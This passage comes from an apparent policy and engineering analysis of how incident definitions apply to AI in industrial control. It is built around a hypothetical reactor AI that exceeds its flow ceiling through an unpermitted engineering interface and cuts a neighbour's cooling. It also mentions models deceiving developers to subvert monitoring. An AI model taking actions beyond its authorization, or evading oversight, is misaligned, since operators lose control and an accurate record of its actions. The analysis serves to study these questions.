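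The backup systems protected the owners' equipment from the dips, as the owners wanted, but the grid operators had a sudden surplus of power. Frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 7% above its nominal level, so operators lowered it by switching off capacitor banks, which raise voltage. NERC found no significant operating problem that evening. But the operators had not expected the loss of load, and planners, who had long prepared for large losses of generation, had not prepared for losses of load on this scale.

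An owner who checked only its own records would have had no reason to doubt that the action was beneficial. POWER Magazine observed in August 2026 that a data centre's event log does not show the grid's troubles as a problem. The reactor's owner would similarly miss any effect on the neighbour if nobody read the neighbour's temperature record.

A different setting might have served both sides. NERC's timings show no more than four dips in any one minute, so a counter set to five would not have triggered. Batteries could probably have carried the servers through the dips, each of which lasted less than a tenth of a second. The transfer was very valuable to the owners compared with having no backup at all, but it may have gained them almost nothing over a less sensitive counter.

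These transfers became a bigger problem over time. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and neighbouring states, recorded another transfer of about 1,500 megawatts in February 2025 and a far larger one on 22 July 2026. In the July event, a line failed and 2,970 megawatts of data centres switched to backup. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to leave the grid. The second group was protecting itself from a disturbance that the first group's protection had caused. PJM's total load fell by about 3,800 megawatts in its largest event of this kind. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes, again without serious damage, but a PJM executive told members in September that "this type of operation is unsustainable", according to PJM (2026).

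Unlike the reactor's AI, the controls in the July 2024 event did what their owners had set them to do. NERC's standards did not cover data centres. In its review, NERC asked whether that should change. It issued an alert with voluntary recommendations in September 2025, and in January 2026 a second incident review from NERC (2026) described similar behaviour at cryptocurrency mines. NERC issued a stronger alert in May. Its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that these load reductions happen within seconds and leave operators little or no time to respond. However, Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) notes that grid companies had to answer the alert's 33 questions but faced no penalty for ignoring its seven recommended actions.

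Binding rules are now close. In July 2026 the federal energy regulator, FERC, ordered NERC to write enforceable standards. Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reported in October that a first set, for computing loads of 50 megawatts or more, had passed its final ballot. PJM expected NERC's requirements for staying connected through a disturbance to follow in 2027. In November, PJM (2026) announced a filing that would impose its own such requirements from 16 January 2027 and give existing sites at least a year to comply. If FERC approves the filing, a transfer like the one in 2024 could become a departure, even though it would benefit the servers just as much.

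### When the benefit is plain

Some benefits are plain, and an investigator who refuses to credit them describes the event wrongly. An operator who saw the temperature reverse at 158 °C, for example, might find these doubts unreasonable.

Suppose instead that the safety system has failed, the reactor has passed 160 °C without a trip, and the vessel will rupture within minutes. The AI sets the flow to 115 and the temperature falls. We can confirm from the logs that the trip did not work and that cooling began when the water arrived. The realistic alternative was a rupture, so the AI probably prevented deaths. Calling the benefit "alleged" in the record would be inaccurate. It would also hide a useful lesson, that the ceiling of 100 was an obstacle to saving the reactor in that situation. A clear benefit from exceeding a limit is one of the better signs that the limit is too strict.

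People can verify a benefit quickly when the effect is immediate, the alternative is well understood, and instruments cover everything the action affected. The original reactor event meets the first condition, but it meets the other two only after someone has simulated the permitted alternatives and read the neighbour's temperature record. If the record shows that the neighbour stayed 20 °C below its own alarm throughout the nine minutes, the risk to it was probably small, and the investigator should drop that objection. Keeping the objection because the AI had no permission would also be a bias.

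The plant can therefore record the avoided trip as a measured result, along with the $400,000 and a note of the assumed outcome without the action. The same entry should include the neighbour's lost cooling and an estimate of the risk when one is available.

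## Defining an incident by harm or near harm

Most published definitions of an AI incident count an event only if it caused harm or, in wider versions, nearly did. They differ on which harms count and how serious the harm must be. Whether the control system's action at the reactor counts as an incident depends mainly on how each definition treats the nine minutes when the neighbouring unit had 12% less cooling.

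The OECD, an intergovernmental organization that develops common standards for AI policy, keeps actual and possible harm apart. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out its two terms. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these harms:

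- injury to people or harm to their health
- disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident".

The reactor event was not an AI incident under the OECD's definition, because nobody was hurt and nothing broke. It might have been one if the shared main had also supplied a town, since the OECD counts even minor disruptions of critical infrastructure. The event was probably an AI hazard, because a busier neighbour could plausibly have overheated, though the definition sets no probability threshold for "plausibly". A circumstance can also be a hazard, so the open engineering interface was arguably one before the AI used it.

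Under the OECD definition, a helpful action that harms anyone is an AI incident, even if the benefits outweigh the harm. If the neighbour had suffered $50,000 of damage, the event would have been an AI incident even though the plant as a whole had a net gain of $350,000.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases drawn largely from news reports, puts harm and near harm in one category. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes its definition, which covers "an alleged harm or near harm event" affecting people, property or the environment and involving an AI system. The reactor event would qualify if the editors thought the neighbour had come close to overheating, but they probably would not hear about it because nothing burned.

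### The EU's serious incidents and the rules now in force

The EU's AI Act requires AI providers to report a narrower category, "serious incidents", to a national authority. These are incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly cause death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under the current text of *Article 73*, a provider has two days to report after learning of an infrastructure disruption, ten days after learning of a death, and 15 days in most other cases.

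The Act does not define "incident" on its own. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes it as an unplanned deviation in performance and gives unexpected system behaviour as an example. The AI's command of 115 would easily meet that description, but the incident would not be a serious one. The draft counts a disruption as irreversible if, for instance, someone has to rebuild physical infrastructure. To count as serious, property damage must leave the property unfit for its purpose and exceed 5% of its purchase price. Even if the neighbour had shut down and restarted the next day, the provider would probably have had nothing to report.

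This duty currently has almost no practical effect on industrial AI. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues point out in *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) that Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk AI systems, and in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. They now take effect on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though those meant for public authorities have a separate 2030 deadline. The provider of an AI that cools a reactor today therefore appears to have no duty under Article 73 even if the reactor explodes, although laws on major industrial accidents would still apply.

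The reactor's AI might still fall outside Article 73 after 2028. The list of sensitive uses covers safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not in chemical manufacturing. To be covered, the AI would have to qualify as a safety component of regulated equipment, such as a pressure vessel. The July amendments exclude AI that only optimizes performance, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A vendor could argue that the automatic trip at 160 °C removes that danger.

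The plant may already have a reporting duty under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, which covers larger chemical manufacturers. NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises data or services, including their integrity. An AI writing a setpoint through an interface it has no permission to use arguably fits that definition. The company must report the incident if it caused severe operational disruption or was "capable of causing" it. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, the draft would limit Article 73 reporting to violations of fundamental rights in sectors that already have equivalent rules, such as NIS2. Other incidents in those sectors would be reported under the existing rules. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after the July amendments.

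### Tiered indicators in the process industry

The American Petroleum Institute's Recommended Practice 754 (RP 754) sorts safety events at refineries and petrochemical plants into four tiers. Tier 1 covers the worst releases of material or energy, such as those that cause a serious injury or an evacuation, or that exceed a set quantity within an hour. Tier 2 covers smaller releases. Tier 3 covers challenges to safety systems, including trips and excursions beyond safe operating limits. Tier 4 covers how well the plant maintains its safeguards, such as whether it completes management of change reviews. Companies use the top two tiers for public comparison and the lower two mainly for their own monitoring.

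The reactor released nothing, so the plant had nothing to record in Tiers 1 and 2. If the AI had obeyed its ceiling, the reactor would have tripped, and the plant would have recorded a demand on the safety system in Tier 3. By breaking the ceiling, the AI prevented the trip and possibly the Tier 3 entry. A plant that judged its AI by Tier 3 trips would therefore score it higher for breaking the ceiling than for obeying it.

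Part of the event might still appear in the lower tiers. If the plant's safe operating limit is 155 °C, the temperature crossed it regardless of what the AI did, so the excursion counts in Tier 3. A Tier 4 indicator on access reviews might reveal the open interface. But neither entry would show that the AI had set the flow to 115.

### The case for counting harm

People keep safety records largely because they want fewer deaths, fires and spills, and an outcome-based register counts those directly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which uses an "effects-based" definition, lists estimating risks for insurance policies as one use of incident data. An insurer covering the plant needs to know how often the AI has damaged something, and a list of exceeded setpoints would be much less useful.

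Harm is also easier to compare between sites. If a second plant had an identical reactor but a flow ceiling of 120, a flow of 115 would be a departure at the first plant and routine at the second, even if the water had the same effect at both. Limits can also be too tight, as some were at the cooling plants Luo and colleagues studied, so a count of departures would partly measure how people set limits.

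Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that a raw incident count combines how readily people report, how much they use the AI, and how often it causes harm per use. Suppose one plant records four harmful events in 8,000 hours of AI control and another records six in 24,000 hours. The second plant has more incidents but half the rate, at 0.25 per 1,000 hours against 0.5. Even the rates may mislead if the first plant's staff report more readily.

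A harm threshold also limits the number of reports. The European Commission says it focuses on serious incidents so that authorities don't receive reports that require no action from them. A supervisory AI may write hundreds of setpoints a day, and if its envelope is badly drawn, many of those could fall outside it.

Classifying a rescue with a spill is also odd. If the safety system had failed and the extra water had stopped the vessel from rupturing, the operators might resent seeing the AI's action recorded as an incident. Managers accountable for the number of incidents would have a reason to switch the AI off, or to widen its envelope until nothing it did could count as one. This argument is only as strong as the link between "incident" and blame. A plant that used the word neutrally, for any event worth investigating, would lose little by applying it to a rescue.

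### Late warnings and luck

The main weakness of an outcome-based register is that it stays empty until something has gone wrong. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks as an aim of Article 73, yet the duty to report begins only after a serious harm. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, find the same pattern across current rules, including most of California's SB 53. They would require escalation before harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the source of the risk and the damage it causes. They base this on the World Health Organization's rule that a single case of smallpox requires notification.

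The reactor event would not meet all three conditions, because the neighbour was not likely to suffer severe, irreversible harm. It might meet the other two, since there was little time and perhaps nobody was watching both the AI's commands and the neighbour's temperature. Gomez and colleagues designed the conditions for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and an industrial plant would need a lower threshold to learn from smaller events.

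Luck also determines what an outcome-based register contains. Suppose 20 plants run the same AI and have the same kind of neighbour, and the AI raises the flow to 115 once at each plant. If the action damages the neighbour 5% of the time, the expected number of harmful events is one, but there is a 36% chance that no plant has anything to record. If only one plant records damage, its engineers may treat it as a local fault, because the other 19 have no entries pointing to a shared weakness.

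Gomez and colleagues recommend assessing small incidents together when they share a root cause, as the EU's rules on digital resilience already require of financial firms. That would help the 20 plants only if they had recorded the harmless cases. Herbosch (2026) raises a similar worry about the law in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, arguing that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be.

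### How close counts as a near miss

The obvious fix is to include near misses, which are events that caused no harm but could have under slightly different conditions. Many hazardous industries routinely record them, but Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. They also list the boundary of a near miss as an open problem. To classify an event as a near miss, someone has to decide which conditions to imagine changing, and by how much.

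Some invented figures show how much depends on this. Suppose a temperature rise of 25 °C would ruin the neighbouring unit's catalyst, and that the unit, when short of water, warms by 0.5 °C a minute at half load and 2.5 °C a minute at full load. It was at half load on the day of the event.

| Neighbour's load | Length of water shortage | Temperature rise | Catalyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half (actual) | 9 minutes (actual) | 4.5 °C | Unharmed |
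| Half | 20 minutes | 10 °C | Unharmed |
| Full | 9 minutes | 22.5 °C | Unharmed |
| Full | 12 minutes | 30 °C | Ruined |

A reviewer who changes only the load, or only lengthens the shortage to 20 minutes, finds no damage and may conclude that the event was not a near miss. A reviewer who changes both finds that the catalyst would have been ruined. Neither has made a mistake, because "slightly different" does not specify how many conditions may change. With enough changes, almost any control action becomes a near miss, even an authorized flow of 98, if the neighbour's own pump had failed that day.

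The plant could replace "slightly" with a probability. Suppose that, in its records, the neighbour runs at full load 40% of the time and a quarter of upsets like this one need the extra water for at least ten minutes. If the two are independent, the same action would ruin the catalyst in about 10% of such upsets. The plant could call an event a near miss whenever the probability of harm exceeds, say, 5%, with a lower threshold where people could die. This rule is better, but it works only if the records cover the full range of the neighbour's loads.

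The calculation also assumes that the AI would have written 115 whatever the neighbour was doing. If the AI could not see the neighbour's condition, the 10% figure does not change. But if it was reading the neighbour's temperature, it might have taken less water from a unit at full load. Reviewers should then vary the conditions in a simulator and let the controller respond, instead of holding its command fixed. Unlike investigators of a human decision, they can run the same software many times.

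A near-miss report can also misstate the AI's role. The reactor was four minutes from a trip, and if the trip had failed, the reactor might have been badly damaged. A shift supervisor could reasonably report a near miss at the reactor and describe the extra water as the action that ended it. The report would then present the unauthorized command as the remedy and might leave out the neighbour. To avoid this, the reviewer would have to treat the reactor's heating and the AI's command as separate events and ask what each could have led to.

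Gomez and colleagues offer a test that relies less on imagined conditions. Their near-miss criterion is whether a narrowly averted incident revealed a failure mode that affects other systems or jurisdictions. They tried their full set of criteria on ten cases. One that met the near-miss criterion was an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, which had caused limited harm but could have led to severe harm. Their framework led them to discard another case they labelled a near miss, an alleged plot to use the poison ricin.

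The reactor event would fit the part about failure modes well, since other plants that run the same AI may have the same open interface. It is less clear that anyone narrowly averted an incident at the neighbouring unit, which warmed by only 4.5 °C in the example above. If the plant records the event anyway because of the interface, it is recording that the AI could do something nobody had allowed, and is no longer judging the event by how close it came to harm.

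### Unsafe control actions

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), set out in a 2018 handbook by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, is a method for identifying in advance how a system could become dangerous. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes its terms. A loss is any harm, damage or cost that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some set of worst-case conditions around it. This is narrower than the OECD's use of the word. An unsafe control action is one that, "in a particular context and worst-case environment, will lead to a hazard".

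Analysts list the commands each controller can give and examine four ways a command could create a hazard. The controller may fail to give it, give it when it is dangerous, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue it for too long or stop it too soon. At this stage they do not consider whether other protections, such as an automatic trip, would prevent the loss.

The analysts might start with two hazards, too little cooling for the reactor and too little for the neighbouring unit. Raising the flow to 115 while the neighbour is running is then an unsafe control action, because in the worst case the neighbour needs the water. Staying at 100 while the reactor heats past 156 °C is also unsafe, because the controller fails to provide cooling that the reactor needs. The trip at 160 °C does not change that classification.

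An outcome-based definition would count either action as an incident only if it caused harm. A definition based on authorization, under which any unpermitted action is an incident, would count only the flow of 115. The three definitions also disagree when the neighbour is shut down and nothing else needs the water.

| What the AI does | Based on harm | Based on authorization | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
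| Sets 115 while the neighbour is running, with no damage | Not an incident | Incident | Unsafe |
| Stays at 100, and the reactor trips without damage | Not an incident | Not an incident | Unsafe |
| Sets 115 while the neighbour is shut down | Not an incident | Incident | Not unsafe |

When raising the flow and leaving it alone are both unsafe, the plant needs another way to cool the reactor. Engineers might let the AI cut the feed, or give the neighbour a reserve supply of water. An investigator who asked only whether the AI had permission, or only whether anyone was hurt, could miss the need for such a change.

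STPA is a method of analysis, though, so a plant would have to adapt it before using it to classify events. The plant could, for example, record every command that the AI gives, or fails to give, in a context that the analysts have marked as unsafe. Nobody would then have to estimate how close each event came to harm, because the analysts would already have assumed the worst case. However, the list of events would be longer. A flow of 100 also takes water from the shared main and could leave the neighbour short in bad enough conditions, so the analysts would have to describe the contexts narrowly to keep ordinary operation off the list.

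The analysis takes skilled work, but not necessarily much of it. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked on it part-time for five months. They found defects, and an earlier analysis would probably have let Google prevent at least four major incidents. The result still depends on what the analysts think to include. Analysts who studied the reactor alone and overlooked the shared main would have marked the failure to add water as unsafe and the flow of 115 as the fix.

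## Defining an incident by departure from authority or specification

Under an authorization-based definition, the AI's command of 115 was an incident because nobody had permitted it, and the effect on the neighbouring unit only determines how serious it was. Many cybersecurity rules for control systems come close to this view because they treat a breach of policy as an incident in itself. The rules for protective equipment on the North American grid apply a similar test to some failures but count others as incidents only if they have consequences.

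### Security policy violations without an attacker

NIST's glossary entry for *security incident* includes the definition that the agency uses in its guide to OT security. Under that definition, an event is an incident if it actually or potentially jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its data. An event is also an incident if it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies. This second criterion requires neither damage nor an attacker. If the plant's security policy allows the AI to write setpoints only through its own channel, using the engineering interface was an incident, and would have been even if the AI had set the flow to a permitted 98.

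The second part might still not cover the extra water. The ceiling of 100 is a process limit, and it probably appears in an operating procedure that nobody thinks of as security policy. Suppose a software update had removed the limit from the AI's own channel, and the AI had written 115 there. It would have broken no access rule, but the neighbouring unit would still have lost the same 12% of its cooling. The plant could cover this case by adding a rule to its security policy that forbids automated accounts from writing values outside their approved ranges.

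Someone might instead argue that the command jeopardized the system's integrity. Guidance on AI in OT from CISA and ASD's ACSC quotes NIST's description of integrity as protection against improper modification or destruction, and extends it from information to technology. A setpoint that nobody approved is arguably an improper modification. But under US federal law's definition of an incident, the jeopardy must arise "without lawful authority". It is unclear how that phrase applies to software that the owner bought, installed and switched on. The part of the definition that covers policy violations does not contain the phrase, so it applies more easily to a legitimate controller.

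NIST's current guide to incident response makes such a case harder to notice. The guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), uses the statutory definition but covers only adverse cybersecurity events, which it defines as those with a negative consequence. A response team that first checked whether an event was adverse would look for a bad consequence before asking whether any policy had been broken. At the reactor, the team would find only a $400,000 saving unless it also checked the neighbour's cooling. All seven of the guide's example incidents involve an attacker. In the one most relevant to a plant, an intruder steals credentials and uses them to make industrial control systems shut down or destroy equipment.

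The main international standards for control-system security, the IEC 62443 series, take their vocabulary from a standard that the International Society of Automation published in 2007. The part that sets requirements for plant owners, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2024), still relies on the 2009 IEC edition of that vocabulary. ISA (2007) defines security to include preventing "intentional or unintentional interference with the proper and intended operation" of a control system, and unintentional interference can occur without an attacker. The 2007 standard also covers online optimizers and advanced control, and therefore software like the reactor's AI, though mainly as something to protect.

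The 2007 vocabulary has separate terms for breaking a rule and causing trouble, and the IADC Lexicon, a drilling industry glossary, reproduces both. Its entry *Security Violation* defines a violation as an act or event that breaches security policy through an intrusion or "the actions of a well-meaning insider". *Security Incident* defines an incident as an adverse event in a system or network, or the threat of one. An engineer who bypasses an access rule to fix a pump has therefore committed a violation, but there may have been no incident.

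"Well-meaning insider" comes close to describing the reactor's AI, but the standard defines an insider as a trusted person, employee, contractor or supplier, and software is none of these. However, IADC Lexicon's *Security Level* also defines "privilege" as an authorization to perform specific functions, and the standard's examples include changing setpoints. IEC's 2024 edition has requirements for least privilege, under which each user gets only the access it needs, and for authenticating software services. Even if the drafters in 2007 had people in mind, the standard is best read today as treating the AI as a user with limited privileges and its writing of 115 through the engineering interface as a violation.

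Other definitions require an actual or possible effect on the process. PERA's *Identifying Control System Cybersecurity Incidents*, a training module for plant owners, quotes one from a later part of the 62443 series. It covers an event outside a system's expected operation that interrupts the control system's service or reduces its quality, or may do so. The reactor event arguably qualifies, but only because the neighbour needed the water. The module's own definition of an industrial cybersecurity incident is an unauthorized activity that threatens the safety, reliability or performance of the process. If the neighbour had been shut down and nothing else had needed the water, the command of 115 would not have met that definition, though it would still have met NIST's.

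PERA sorts the causes of events into failures of equipment or software, unauthorized actions by employees or contractors, and cyberattacks. The list does not include an AI that works as its training shaped it to but exceeds its permission. That omission is understandable in a module about hackers and faulty devices, but it matters more in guidance written specifically about AI.

### Attack and failure in the guidance on AI

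In the December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology, CISA and ASD's ACSC tell owners to update their incident response plans and safety procedures to cover malicious activity against an AI system and AI system failure. Nobody attacked the reactor's AI, so the first does not apply.

Whether the AI failed depends on what it was supposed to do. The guidance does not define failure, but it discusses states in which an AI does not produce accurate and reliable results, and it recommends returning to conventional automation when outputs fall below performance and safety thresholds. The command of 115 did cool the reactor, but an engineer could reasonably say that the AI failed to stay within its limits, and a plant could write its plan that way. Still, a shift supervisor who has just watched the AI prevent a trip is unlikely to look for instructions under "AI system failure".

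Other parts of the guidance would help the plant detect the event. Under the guidance, owners should set safe operating bounds, log the AI's inputs and outputs, and use safety thresholds to bring a person into the decision when an AI is changing control logic. The agencies warn that problems with an AI in direct control can escalate before operators notice them. A plant that followed this advice would probably have an alert showing that the flow had gone above 100, but it would still have to decide for itself whether the event was an incident.

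The guidance sets a lower threshold for vendors, recommending that they disclose any indication that their AI can "provide improper advice or take inappropriate action", even if the action has done no harm. A vendor that learned of the reactor event would therefore have a reason to warn every other customer. But the vendor may not learn of it, because the plant's incident plan may not have a category that prompts anyone to report it to the vendor. Since the guidance is voluntary, a plant is free to add a category for AI actions outside approved limits, whatever their result.

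### Misoperations on the North American grid

Grid engineers use a more exact rule. The grid's protection systems use relays to detect dangerous conditions, such as short circuits, and trip circuit breakers to isolate the affected equipment. Under NERC's standard PRC-004-6, *Protection System Misoperation Identification and Correction*, in force since April 2021, a misoperation occurs when a "composite protection system" does not work "as intended for protection purposes". A composite protection system is the combined protection for one piece of equipment, such as all the relays that guard a particular line.

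Each time a protection system opens a breaker on the main grid, the owner has 120 days to determine whether its equipment misoperated, even if nobody has noticed any damage. A review is also mandatory when protection fails and an operator has to isolate the equipment by hand, even if the operator succeeds.

Misoperations fall into six categories, because protection can fail to trip, trip too slowly or trip unnecessarily, and each can happen during a fault or in some other condition, such as a power swing. The standard treats these categories differently, as its examples show.

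| Event | Misoperation? |
|---|---|
| A transformer trips because of a fault on a line, although the line's own protection clears the fault properly | Yes |
| A line's protection clears a fault too slowly, and an adjacent line trips as well | Yes |
| Both of a line's high-speed schemes fail, a slower scheme on the same line clears the fault, and nothing else trips | No |
| One of a transformer's relays fails during a transformer fault, but another trips the transformer | No |
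| A relay switches a capacitor bank as part of ordinary voltage control | Outside the standard |

Customers may have kept their power when the transformer in the first row tripped, and the transformer may have returned to service within the hour. The trip is still a misoperation, because the fault was elsewhere and the trip was unnecessary. Even if losing the transformer had happened to relieve an overloaded cable nearby, the owner would still have to record a misoperation and look for the cause, since the transformer's protection was not installed to relieve the cable.

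A slow trip counts as a misoperation only if the delay caused the protection on at least one other piece of equipment to operate. Suppose a line's protection should clear a fault in 0.1 seconds but takes 0.5. If the next line belongs to someone else and its backup protection is set to wait 0.6 seconds, nothing else trips and there is no misoperation. If that backup is set to wait 0.4 seconds, the next line trips too, and the same delay is a misoperation.

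According to the standard's supporting text, this is because specifying a precise tolerance for every type of protection system would be impractical, and the drafters did not want owners to have to document exact operating times. They wanted owners to check whether relays act in the planned order, with the faulted equipment's own protection acting before its neighbours' backup. A trip on neighbouring equipment is a clear sign that the order went wrong. However, some warning signs go unreported under this definition. In the third row, two high-speed schemes failed on the same line at the same time, and the owner has no misoperation to report.

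That row also reflects the decision to judge the layers of protection as a whole, so the failure of one relay does not count if another does the job in time. This is reasonable for redundant equipment, and it keeps trivial faults out of the statistics. Whether it would excuse the reactor's AI, which had an independent trip behind it, depends on what the trip was protecting.

PRC-004-6 is therefore a mixed rule. It counts unnecessary trips whatever their effect, but slow trips only when they have a particular effect. The EU's draft guidance on AI is mixed in another way, since it describes an incident as a deviation but requires a report only after serious harm.

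"As intended" in the definition of misoperation means more than following instructions. One of the standard's examples is a capacitor bank that trips when switched on because someone entered the wrong relay settings. The relay followed its settings, but the trip is still a misoperation. By the same logic, the false frequency trips during the Blue Cut fire look like unnecessary trips, although the inverters followed their approved settings. A test based on purpose can identify failures that a test based on permission would miss. The purpose test works well for relays because their purpose is narrow. A supervisory AI has a much broader purpose, and someone could cite "keep the reactor running" to justify the flow of 115.

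The exclusion of ordinary control matters most for AI. The standard does not cover generator controls, turbine and boiler controls, or other facility control systems, even when they open a breaker. It also excludes protective relays while they are being used for control. A reverse power relay, for example, detects that a generator has begun to draw power from the grid instead of supplying it. The standard applies if the relay disconnects the generator because the turbine driving it has unexpectedly tripped, but not if the disconnection is the last step of a planned shutdown. This is because owners routinely use these relays for control, and a planned disconnection gives no information about how well the protection works.

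An AI that supervised a power plant and exceeded its setpoint limits would fall on the control side of this line. The standard covers relays but leaves out most automatic controls, even though its own justification cites misoperations of both. In a 2011 letter quoted in *Protection System Misoperation Identification and Correction*, NERC's president, Gerry Cauley, wrote that nearly all major system failures, except perhaps those from severe weather, had spread partly because of misoperations of "relays or automatic controls".

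Once an owner has identified the cause of a misoperation, it has 60 days to write a corrective action plan and to evaluate whether its other protection systems need the same correction. In one sample plan, a relay misoperates because of a firmware fault, and the owner finds 12 relays across its system that need the update. Instead of writing a plan, an owner can declare that a correction is beyond its control or would not make the grid more reliable. For example, making a relay less sensitive might prevent one false trip but make it miss a real problem later. An owner violates the standard by reviewing events late or by failing to write or carry out a plan, but not by having a misoperation.

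ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) shows what this kind of register can measure. In the region of the North American grid that ReliabilityFirst oversees, misoperations fell from 277 in 2016 to 133 in 2024. The misoperation rate is the share of protection operations that were misoperations. For equipment at 138 kilovolts, the voltage of nearly half the region's line mileage, the rate ranged from 4.4% in 2022 to 9.7% in 2020. At 500 and 765 kilovolts it ranged from about 12% to around 30%, but protection operates so rarely at those voltages that a few events can change the rate a lot.

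The region can calculate a rate because owners review correct operations as well as incorrect ones. A plant that logged every setpoint its AI wrote could calculate a rate of departures in the same way. The falling count is encouraging, and ReliabilityFirst believes its quarterly reviews have helped, but owners have also been replacing old relays, so the decline does not prove that the reviews work.

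Knowing the causes would also help a plant. Over five years, 39% of the region's misoperations came from human errors such as incorrect settings, and 44% came from equipment failures. The other 17% had unknown or miscellaneous causes. ReliabilityFirst considers the unknown cases likely to recur, because nobody found the underlying problem.

NERC and its regions judge severity separately from whether an event counts as a misoperation. A misoperation gets an impact score based on voltage, category, cause and type of equipment. One event in 2024, in which protection failed to disconnect a generator during a fault, scored 0.94, compared with a regional goal of an average below 0.6. Reviewers can therefore record a harmless trip as a misoperation without rating it as severe as that failure.

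### Subversion of controls in California and New York

Of the laws on AI, California's SB 53 moves most clearly away from defining incidents by harm. It has applied since January 2026 to developers of the largest general-purpose models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident it lists still require actual harm: unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.

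The fourth clause covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. The deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk and occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and must also alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

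The harm requirement is probably dropped here because deception makes it harder for a developer to learn of harm. If a model has disabled the monitoring, it makes little sense to wait for the monitoring to show damage. This reasoning partly applies to a plant. An AI that disguised its command as an engineer's would leave investigators with a false log, which is a worse problem than an excessive flow that the AI set openly.

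The fourth clause is still much narrower than an authorization-based definition. It would not cover the reactor's AI, even if the AI were a frontier model, because the AI exceeded its limit without deceiving anyone. The clause still would not apply if the AI had disguised the command, because that would have deceived the plant rather than the developer. The threshold for catastrophic risk is also very high, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Applying the clause requires estimating that risk, which raises some of the same difficulty as deciding how close a near miss came to harm.

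New York adopted the same definition in its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. AI developers have sometimes used a broader definition. In 2026, they reported it as an incident when AI agents exceeded their permitted scope during security tests.

### The argument for counting every departure

The case for defining plant incidents by authorization rests on three claims about the reactor event: it was immediately clear that the AI had exceeded its authority, the safety analysis behind the plant's limits no longer covered how the plant was operating, and the good result showed that a barrier had failed.

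Software can check authority by comparing 115 with 100 in a fraction of a second, while the neighbour's temperature is still rising and somebody can act. Deciding whether the event was a near miss takes much longer, because reviewers have to work out what might have happened to the neighbour. The authority check is also harder to bias. Knowing that the AI saved $400,000 may tempt a reviewer to find that the neighbour was never in danger, but it doesn't affect the comparison of 115 with 100.

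This definition works only where someone has written down a precise limit. An instruction such as "keep the plant safe" gives the software nothing specific to compare an action with. A written limit can also mislead the software. In Luo and colleagues' study, an authorized chiller setting looked like a breach. Even grid owners, who have detailed specifications and decades of practice, get 120 days under PRC-004-6 to decide whether a trip was a misoperation.

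The objection narrows the claim but does not refute it. The plant can immediately check numerical limits and access permissions, which are the limits the reactor's AI exceeded. For less exact limits, the plant can open a provisional record and correct it later. The grid standard similarly allows an owner that is unsure to classify an operation as a misoperation and continue investigating.

The claim about safety analysis concerns what the engineers knew when they set the ceiling. Suppose the shared main carries 225 cubic metres an hour and the reactor was taking its full 100, leaving 125 for the neighbour. Raising the reactor's flow to 115 cuts the neighbour's to 110, which is the 12% loss. If the engineers had shown that 125 was enough for the neighbour at any load, then until the command they had good reason to think it was safe. The neighbour may still have been safe during those nine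 minutes, but the engineers no longer had grounds for saying so, because nobody had studied a flow of 110.

Plants normally take care to avoid that position. NIST's guide to OT security calls for both the vendor and the user to test software updates thoroughly before installation, and for control engineers to assess changes together with security and IT staff. A human engineer who wanted to raise the ceiling to 115 would have to go through such a review. The AI made an equivalent change to the process in seconds, and the owner found out afterwards.

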